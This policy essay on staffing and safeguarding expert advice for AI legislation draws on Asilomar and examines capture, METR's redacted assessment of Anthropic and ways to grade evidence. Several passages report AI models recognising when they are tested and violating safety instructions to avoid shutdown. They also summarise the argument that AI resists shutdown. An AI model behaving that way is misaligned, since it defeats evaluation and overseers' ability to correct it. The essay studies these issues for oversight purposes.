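Just before that, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had insisted on a lay chair and more public members for the advisory committee. Fredrickson worried that they wouldn't understand the science. He changed his mind after Ray Thornton, a former congressman, took over as chair and political tension fell. By about 1982 the committee had relaxed most of the rules. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

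### Was it a good model?

Berg came to be seen as Asilomar's chief defender, but in a March 1977 interview quoted in Distillations, when bills to regulate the research were already before Congress, he said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know whether he would do it again. He later argued that scientists had earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting reporters watch, and that the rules had allowed research to continue safely. Walters agrees, and contrasts this openness with officials' false reassurance about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic.

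The National Library of Medicine reports no new epidemic germ from three decades of this research. But that mostly shows the danger was smaller than people feared, which the organisers couldn't have known in 1975. Fredrickson wisely proposes judging the conference without counting either the absence of disasters or the benefits that followed. The claim about trust is harder to accept as it stands, since he also describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after the meeting. Trust seems to have recovered only after NIH published its deliberations and admitted outsiders.

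Critics mostly object to who set the agenda. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls Asilomar a political event designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would run voluntary controls. She argues that this required the organisers to keep out questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Berg's group had asked for an NIH committee seven months before the conference, which partly supports her account. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the conference's lasting influence came from its approach of having scientists govern themselves, not from its particular rules. Krimsky, whom GMWatch cites, observed that scientists tend not to think they are open to the influences that sway public officials.

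The clearest case is biological weapons. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), the working group on bacteria wanted the conference to call for a treaty banning genetically altered organisms for military purposes. Baltimore said in opening the meeting that gene splicing was possibly the most potent technique available for biological warfare, but that the meeting wasn't designed to address that use. Meselson, who knew both genetics and biological weapons and had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon the US biological weapons programme, did not attend. When participants asked in the final session why the call for a treaty was missing, Baltimore replied that opinion was split over whether this was a practical question or one about free inquiry.

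The decision to exclude biological weapons from the Asilomar conference is easy to defend, since 150 biologists couldn't have negotiated a treaty in four days. But the organisers should have named someone to take up the subject. An international ban on biological weapons came into force a month later, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret weapons programme using the technique, and a statement from Asilomar probably wouldn't have stopped it.

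The conference gave commercial use little more attention. Its final statement warned that industrial applications might cause serious problems and postponed large-scale work with harmful products, but the conference did not discuss who would regulate companies. Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed the 1974 letter and applied for a patent on gene splicing the same year.

The complaint that Asilomar set aside ethical questions is less convincing, because the Cambridge board also set aside what it called "philosophical issues". Broad membership therefore doesn't guarantee a broad agenda. But an elected council had set the board's task, while at Asilomar scientists set the agenda for discussing their own research.

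### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at the same site for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the organisers invited regulators, social scientists, business people, artists and 60 younger researchers. The programme included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms outdoors. Luis Campos, the historian who led the planning, told the audience that people remember the 1975 meeting in three competing ways: as responsible self-government, as a needless interruption of research, and as an elite's attempt to avoid regulation.

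Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers invited in 1975, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the ..." Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan microbiologist, told the same reporter that few people did such work in 1975 and that researchers alone shouldn't make these decisions. In the Ford School's *Scientists meet for the 50 year anniversary of genetic science conference* (2025), the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy suggested that scientists also use displays of responsibility to argue that they don't need outside control.

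The wider 2025 conference produced less agreement than the 1975 meeting, whose rules NIH adopted within a day. Participants in 2025 could publish a statement if at least 30 of them signed it, and some left frustrated. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody in 2025 was waiting to restart paused experiments, but legislators can expect a broad panel with a broad agenda to decide less. Broad membership works better with a narrow question, as it did in Cambridge.

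### Rules for membership and agenda

The simplest way to choose disciplines is to write down each step that would have to happen for harm to occur, then ask who has studied it. At Asilomar the list would have included an altered bacterium surviving in the gut and spreading between people, and the organisers would have seen that they needed more than gene splicers. For a panel on whether a chatbot could help a novice build a biological weapon, the list might look like this:

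| What would have to happen | Who has studied it |
|---|---|
| The model gives correct instructions despite its safeguards | Independent AI testers |
| The novice obtains the materials | Biosecurity officials and suppliers |
| The laboratory work succeeds | Microbiologists, especially those who train beginners |
| The germ spreads | Epidemiologists |
| Doctors or police fail to notice in time | Public health and law enforcement officials |

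A panel of AI researchers could answer only the first row with much authority.

A panel should have at least two members from each serious school of thought, and any member should have the right to publish a dissent alongside the main findings. Science for the People sent Asilomar an open letter demanding public participation. Organisers handed out copies, but the conference never formally discussed it. The group had no member there, and Jonathan King, who belonged to it, said that putting "one left guy" among 150 people would have been a set-up. Lewis was alone in his dissent, but he had relevant expertise, a seat on the working group and a signed page in its report. An AI panel should include people who think the extreme risks are exaggerated as well as people who fear them.

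People affected by a technology know things that experts miss, such as which harms matter and which precautions would work in practice. In Cambridge, laboratory technicians faced the greatest exposure, and the city made sure the safety committees included someone to represent them. For an AI bill, the equivalents might be the people who keep hospital networks running during a cyberattack, or victims of AI-assisted fraud.

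Lay members can join the experts, as they did at NIH, or sit separately and question them, as in Cambridge. Separate panels suit disputes over how much risk a community should accept, because lay members who are outnumbered on a technical committee may defer to the specialists. If the question is mainly whether a test works, a few lay members on an expert panel are probably enough to catch unexplained assumptions.

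The chair shouldn't choose the members alone. Berg seems to have chosen well by his own standard, scientific knowledge, but his list reflected his view of what the meeting was about. A legislature could invite nominations from scientific societies, affected groups and the public, have leaders of both parties agree on the chair, and publish the proposed names for comment before appointing anyone. That might take a month or two, and a committee without that time could at least publish its reasons for each choice.

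The committee that commissions the advice should also decide what the panel may not discuss. It should list each excluded subject in writing, with the reason and the body that will handle it instead. Panel members should be able to report when an excluded subject turns out to affect the answer. Under these rules, the working group on bacteria could have sent its paragraph on weapons to the body responsible for that subject.

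### How AI differs

Universities did most of the early gene splicing with federal money, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. A few companies do the leading work on AI, mostly with private money. A panel's recommendations would bind them only if they agreed or if a legislature passed a law.

When gene splicing became commercial, the NIH rules didn't bind firms without federal grants, and the bill that might have covered them had died. Some firms submitted their plans to the NIH committee voluntarily. Scheffler's history of the Boston area found that local rules filled part of the gap. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for a US site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge despite the city's stricter ordinance, partly because the political fight there was over and neighbouring towns were unpredictable. AI companies might likewise accept a strict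 law if it were stable. But Biogen had to build near MIT and Harvard to attract scientists, and it needed the city's permission to use the sewers. An AI company can serve people in Cambridge from another state, so a town has much less bargaining power over it.

The 1974 pause worked partly because the people who called for it ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments. An engineer from an AI company can't promise that the company will stop training a model. AI developers also have no agreed equivalent of bacteria that die outside the laboratory, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. Safety tests are less reassuring too, because some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, which the mice in the polyoma experiments could not.

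The hardest choice is what to do with the companies' own experts. Asilomar is a reason not to let them dominate, but a panel with none could misread the evidence, as the working group on bacteria nearly misread the evidence on epidemics. The UN's AI panel gave four of its 40 seats to employees of large technology firms, and a legislature could set a similar limit. The legislature should choose those members itself rather than let their employers nominate them. The companies can send other staff as witnesses, who would answer questions in public but not vote on the findings.

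## Keeping the advice independent

A legislature can appoint a well-balanced panel and still get slanted advice, because companies, funders and campaigners keep trying to influence the experts after their appointment. Political scientists call it capture when public decisions, or the advice behind them, are steered toward a special interest and away from the public interest. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described what she called information capture, in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit. A company can also gain similar power by holding information that nobody else has.

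People allege capture far more often than they prove it, and most accusations about AI advice establish only a motive. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warns that a rule isn't captured just because it matches one group's wishes, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A developer that already tests its models might support a testing law because it would cost the developer nothing extra, and the law might still be good for everyone else. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Carpenter asks accusers to say what the public interest required, and to show that the policy moved away from it toward the industry and that the industry acted to bring this about.

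### Routes of influence

Outsiders can steer advice by at least six routes, and none of them requires anybody to lie.

| Route | How it steers advice | How it can happen in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Researchers avoid questions that might cost them the next grant | Companies pay for university research and sponsor academic events |
| Access to data | The owner of the data decides what outsiders can study | A developer turns down an evaluator's request |
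| Framing | The choice of question or definition makes some options look natural | A briefing on "safety standards" covers only voluntary ones |
| Staff placements | An outside body pays for an aide in a legislator's office | A foundation finances fellowships in Congress |
| Career moves | Advisers go easy on a possible employer | An evaluator discusses a job with the company under review |
| Control over publication | The company decides what the public may read | A contract lets the developer remove passages from a report |

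An aide can look up records of advisers' funding and career moves, but slanted framing leaves hardly any record, so the best safeguard against it is to have people who disagree read the draft.

### What AI companies put in writing

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington have the best data on what outside groups submit to the US government about AI. They searched for dockets, the public files in which federal agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. They found 40 about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to some official response. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with mass mailings and stray attachments, leaving 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked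 up by hand.

Tran and colleagues found that business comments to agencies cited few sources, which suggests that companies were not flooding agencies with technical material. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more than did the firms they often represent, which may reflect a division of labour.

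A company that cites few sources can still have undue influence, though. An agency may accept its claim about a frontier model without a citation because the company built the model. The study shows that companies weren't overwhelming agencies with literature in these comments, but it doesn't rule out information capture.

The self-citation results are more useful to someone reading submissions. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them, about 5%, made 55% of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. So it makes more sense to check each organisation's footnotes than to distrust one sector. The method probably undercounts self-citation by businesses, because it relies on authors' listed affiliations and businesses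 mostly cite websites, which often don't list them.

About 42% of research citations were to papers that were still preprints at the time. Of the individual preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. No type of commenter cited preprints reliably more often than the others. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

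The researchers also fit the commenters into Pielke's roles, with civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates. The data are not enough to support this, because the study did not record what each comment recommended, and an organisation can cite forty varied sources in support of a single ban.

### Congress keeps no docket

The study can't show whether any citation changed an official's mind, and other research on agencies is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies do respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment they are about to reject, which helps them defend the rule in court.

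US law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive, and most agencies post them online. But no one has to publish the draft clauses that lobbyists email to legislative aides, and AI companies' lobbyists do offer congressional offices whole bills. A company that submits a thin public comment may be making its main case in a private meeting.

Research on that less visible activity is thinner. Tran and colleagues cite work on lobbying, on the media and on the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, and conclude that industry has an "enormous advantage" in all three. Kevin Wei and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy (which includes lobbying), and ten mentioned influence over academics. Interviews like these record what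 informed people have noticed or suspect, but can't show how many votes changed.

Alexander Furnas and colleagues found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both sides of the partisan divide. An adviser who relies on studies that one party's staff already know may therefore look partisan to the other party, even without having taken any money. A committee could ask both parties' staff to nominate studies before the work starts.

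### Money on every side

Laura Hiscott argues against industry money in *Smokescreen* (2025) by comparing AI firms with tobacco companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. She accepts that the comparison has limits, since some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own products. She also cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty, and 97% of faculty in ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. These percentages are weak evidence of distortion, because "at some point" could cover a single grant ten years ago. Ties are so common that a rule against appointing anyone who has them would leave few experts to choose from.

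The dispute over *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which a group of mostly academic researchers published in late 2024, is partly about such ties. One author, Joelle Pineau, led AI research at Meta at the time. Another, Fei-Fei Li, who also helped lead California's working group, had co-founded an AI company, World Labs. These ties matter more to readers who regard calls for better evidence as a delaying tactic. In the group's defence, both affiliations were public, and it wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices, which would be an odd request if it were serving those companies' interests. Still, a busy aide shouldn't have to look up each author, so a group like this should print its members' company roles and shareholdings beside their names.

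Safety groups face the same charge. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was also a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Defenders can answer that scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, that offices choose whom to accept, and that few offices could otherwise afford an AI specialist. A fair test for an office is whether it would accept an equally qualified fellow paid by OpenAI. If it wouldn't, it should explain to its constituents why it accepted a fellow funded by a safety group, or at least disclose who pays.

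In a post on X, Bass (2026) claimed that a foundation with more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock finances much of the AI safety movement. He said this made METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, financially dependent on Anthropic, and that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are his own and unconfirmed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment, so the payroll claim is wrong if he meant it literally. METR could still have an indirect interest, because the foundation can give more away if its Anthropic stock rises. METR could answer that question by publishing its funders and the size of their grants.

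Critics also accuse the AI companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation for frontier developers that included outside testing and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulation can favor large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion and 10% at a company with $50 million.

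A bill can avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers. Carpenter's warning also applies here, since a company may support a rule because it is profitable, because it is right, or both. Sacks is a technology investor, so readers can question his interests too. It is more useful for a legislator to ask what the rule would cost a company that doesn't exist yet. An economist with no stake in the market could estimate that without determining anyone's motives.

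### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team was investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold if overall progress runs, or looks set to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

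The fullest public summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the staff's use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but still gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and it kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

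METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

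The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff also said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

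METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists the missing items, which include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld these details because they were confidential and might help other companies move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

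With only the public figures, a careful reader could conclude that progress had probably sped up, but couldn't easily tell a speed-up of 1.4 times from one of 2 times, the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up are also missing from the public version, as Cotra points out. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, and she still concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She knows the people who wrote the assessment and has grounds to trust their judgment, but a senator who has never heard of METR has no such grounds.

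Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves to be taken seriously, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should hesitate to publish methods for advancing it faster. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company has publicly assessed, item by item, which passages needed removing.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what outsiders can learn from the unedited version. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and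 thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was not false, but it left out the most important doubt. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

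Halfway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. For a legislator, this is more troubling than the redactions because METR knows what the redacted evidence shows, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what the check would have found.

### How well the safeguards work

Disclosure takes the least effort of any safeguard and is the easiest to do badly. METR has told readers that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this with approval but argues that it proves METR isn't independent. He writes that the standard for accountants would require anyone who had lived with or dated the people they audit to step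 aside. Disclosure gave him the facts for his criticism, which is much of its purpose, but it did not reduce the ties. A declaration also needs amounts and dates, because "has received industry funding" describes a large part of the field.

Recusal, or stepping aside from decisions in which one has a stake, reduces conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the member's work. Disclosure and review are better than silence but weaker than recusal, because the member still helped to produce the findings. A panel can require anyone discussing a job with a company to stop work on that company until the talks end, and for some months afterwards if they lead to an offer. The field is too small for a panel to exclude everyone who has ever talked to a lab.

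Mixed funding protects an adviser only if the funders want different things. Three foundations whose wealth depends on the same company's shares count as one funder for this purpose. Public money would help, although the legislature can cut it, as Congress did when it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment. Advisers can also depend on a company for more than money. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, yet an evaluator who needs Anthropic's data depends on the company for access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges correctly points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, a power that only a law could remove.

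A right to publish matters more than any of these, because without it nobody learns that the others have failed. METR's terms have improved quickly. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto publication or redact anything, though it did neither. Under the terms for the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR also has a record of publishing unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it had too small a sample. That record is the best answer to the charge that METR is a tame evaluator, but it's not a complete one, because some findings that alarm the public,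 such as very fast progress, might please investors.

A public log of redactions lets readers see that something was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a short statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. November's table of missing evidence went further. For legislators, a good log would give each item's general subject, who asked for its removal, the reason, how much the conclusion depends on it, and a date for reconsidering the secrecy. METR warned that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid, so a log will always have gaps.

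Someone also has to judge the reasons for withholding evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR said it had not considered whether withholding the non-public evidence was appropriate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave one of its own Claude models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report omitted or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a note that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's work. Such a review might catch careless mistakes, but Anthropic chose and trained the reviewer and set its question. A retired judge or an official with a security clearance would be a more convincing reviewer.

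### What a staffer can check

An aide can look for most signs of failure in an afternoon, with the report, the contract and a search engine.

| Safeguard | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The statement gives no amounts or dates, or a quick search finds a tie it omits |
| Recusal | A member worked on a company's case while discussing a job there |
| Mixed funding | The body couldn't pay its staff next year without its largest funder, or its main funders hold the same company's shares |
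| Right to publish | The contract allows a veto, or the body has never published a finding that its subject disliked |
| Redaction log | The entries give no reasons, or the main conclusion rests on evidence that no outsider has read |
| Access to data | The company cancelled a check partway through, or the evaluator saw only documents that the company had selected |
| Sources | Most of the footnotes lead back to the adviser's own organisation |

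These signs don't prove that the advice is wrong, but the aide can use them to decide what to ask the adviser and whom to ask for a second opinion.

A committee can also subpoena evidence, which evaluators can't do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to see METR's full assessment. Members and a cleared technical aide could read it in a closed session and then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the estimate of about two. Voters would still have to trust other people's reading of the evidence, but those people would include members of both parties, whom Anthropic can't shut out. But a leak would give competitors the methods Anthropic wanted to protect, and companies that expect a subpoena may show evaluators less. A law that gave evaluators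 a right of access, with penalties for leaking, would reduce both problems.

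## Grading the evidence and stating uncertainty

A well-chosen, independent panel still has to turn several hundred studies into sentences that a legislator can use. Nobody could check a sentence like "Studies suggest that AI may pose serious risks" or tell how much weight it deserves. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, and many groups that write treatment guidelines use GRADE, which rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for faults such as biased methods, conflicting results, or patients unlike those the guideline covers.

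AI policy has no agreed equivalent. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* select sources by their own judgment of originality, impact and openness about methods. That lets them use good work that no journal has reviewed, but it doesn't give a legislator a visible grade. A panel could borrow from GRADE and from the climate panel, the IPCC, and work like this:

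1. Break the question into claims that could turn out to be false. "Is AI bad for cybersecurity?" contains at least three: that models can find flaws in software, that criminals use them to do so, and that attacks do more damage as a result.
2. Sort the studies on each claim by kind. Ten benchmark results have many of the same weaknesses, so they count for less than ten independent pieces of evidence.
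3. Mark down studies with weak methods, an interested author or no outside review, and studies that measured something other than the claim.
4. Have every member write down a judgment before the group discusses it.
5. Rate the evidence and the agreement, then choose the most precise wording that the ratings justify.
6. Publish a short account of how the panel got there.

### What each kind of evidence can support

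Benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks, are the most plentiful evidence about AI. CyberGym, for example, has 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce a known security flaw in real software. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best models succeeded on 83.1% of them in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. This is strong evidence that models have improved at such tasks but much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker may have to find a flaw that nobody has described, break into a defended network and avoid notice. A score can also be too high because the model saw the answers in training, or too low because the testers gave it poor tools.

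Controlled studies with people can show that AI caused a change, because they compare similar people with and without it. In a 2025 field experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with no AI, and students with a version that gave hints did 127% better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed when researchers assessed them later. If researchers had measured only practice, the chatbot would have looked helpful. Results like these apply to particular people, tasks and models, and the model may be out of date by publication. For the worst dangers, researchers have to use harmless substitutes, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a weapon.

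In staged tests, researchers put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. The UN panel's 2026 report describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One clear case disproves the claim that a model would never do this, but even a hundred wouldn't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because researchers design the situations to provoke it. A test in which the model behaves well is also weaker evidence than it seems, since models can often recognise that they are being tested.

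Recorded incidents show that a harm has happened. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. That figure is a minimum, and it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many such images exist. A higher count next year could mean more abuse or more searching. The incident databases maintained by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have the same problem.

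Trend forecasts extend past measurements into the future, so their results can depend on the starting date. In the METR data that the UN panel reproduces, the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months after October 2024. These forecasts can help a legislature decide how soon to review a law, but they can't show that the trend will continue.

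Theoretical arguments deal with dangers that nobody has observed. According to one well-known argument, an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Researchers can use such an argument to work out what would have to be true for the danger to arise, and then test for those conditions, but they can't get a probability from it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues checked whether the conditions for losing control of AI were met and concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

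The shutdown argument and the shutdown tests are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because they have different weaknesses and the same mistake is unlikely to explain both.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has used graded language for longer than any other body that assesses a contested science for governments on this scale. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two separate measures.

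Confidence is how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two ratings to judge confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this, but more evidence and more agreement should raise confidence.

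Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Authors express it in words with fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A coin toss shows why both confidence and likelihood are necessary. Anyone can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. But somebody who doesn't know whether a new model will resist shutdown shouldn't describe that outcome as "about as likely as not", a phrase Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against using to mean "we don't know".

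IPCC authors usually give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. If they can't tell whether an effect will be positive or negative, they assign no confidence level and explain what the direction depends on. If they know the direction but not the size, they state the direction. With more knowledge, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability. Most AI safety findings belong near the low end of this scale.

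Under the guidance, authors should also rate a cause and its effect separately. This is useful for AI, where many claims are conditional. A panel might have high confidence that a stolen model could not be recovered, but low confidence about whether anyone will steal one.

Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC hasn't updated its system for stating uncertainty since 2010, although critics complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. An AI panel would probably do better with a simpler version that used confidence levels throughout and gave likelihoods only where it had good data, always with numbers.

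### How readers misread the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most of them quoted from the IPCC's 2007 report, and asked what probability the authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and others saw a numerical range next to each term.

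Most readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them read "very likely", which means at least 90%, as less than 70%. When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC meant less than 10%. Including numbers in the sentence lowered that median to 17% and reduced the share of all estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Access to the table helped only slightly.

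A later study of about 10,000 people in 24 countries found similar results. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did so when they also saw numbers. Fordham University reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%. Printing the numbers is therefore worthwhile, but most readers will still misinterpret the terms. None of these studies tested legislators, who might do better because they read more official reports, or worse because they have more at stake.

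Negative words such as "unlikely" can make readers think scientists disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought "unlikely" and "there is a small possibility" meant roughly the same probability, about 20%. But in one experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% when the scientist called it "a small possibility". In another, readers inferred more scientific agreement from "10–33%" than from "unlikely". A panel that thinks a severe AI harm is improbable but possible should therefore write "there is a small chance (10–33%)".

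Experts sometimes hide their doubts because they expect admitting them to reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The results may not fully carry over to AI, because the experiments dealt with facts rather than forecasts of catastrophe, but they give a panel little reason to overstate its confidence.

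### Why consensus can understate a danger

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse et al., 2013) argues that climate scientists tend to be too cautious, although critics often accuse expert panels of alarmism. It found that IPCC reports had underestimated several effects of global warming and had overestimated others less often. It attributes this pattern to professional norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation, since a scientist who wrongly predicts something dramatic loses more standing than one who was too cautious.

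Rules that require everyone to agree can strengthen this tendency. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any further speeding-up of the ice sheets' flow because published research offered no agreed way to estimate it. The report explained the omission, but anyone who saw only the range could take 59 centimetres as the maximum. PIK, a German climate research institute, describes a study for London that added published estimates of ice melt and reached an upper limit of 1.9 metres by 2100, about three times as high. A city planning flood barriers needs to know about the higher figure.

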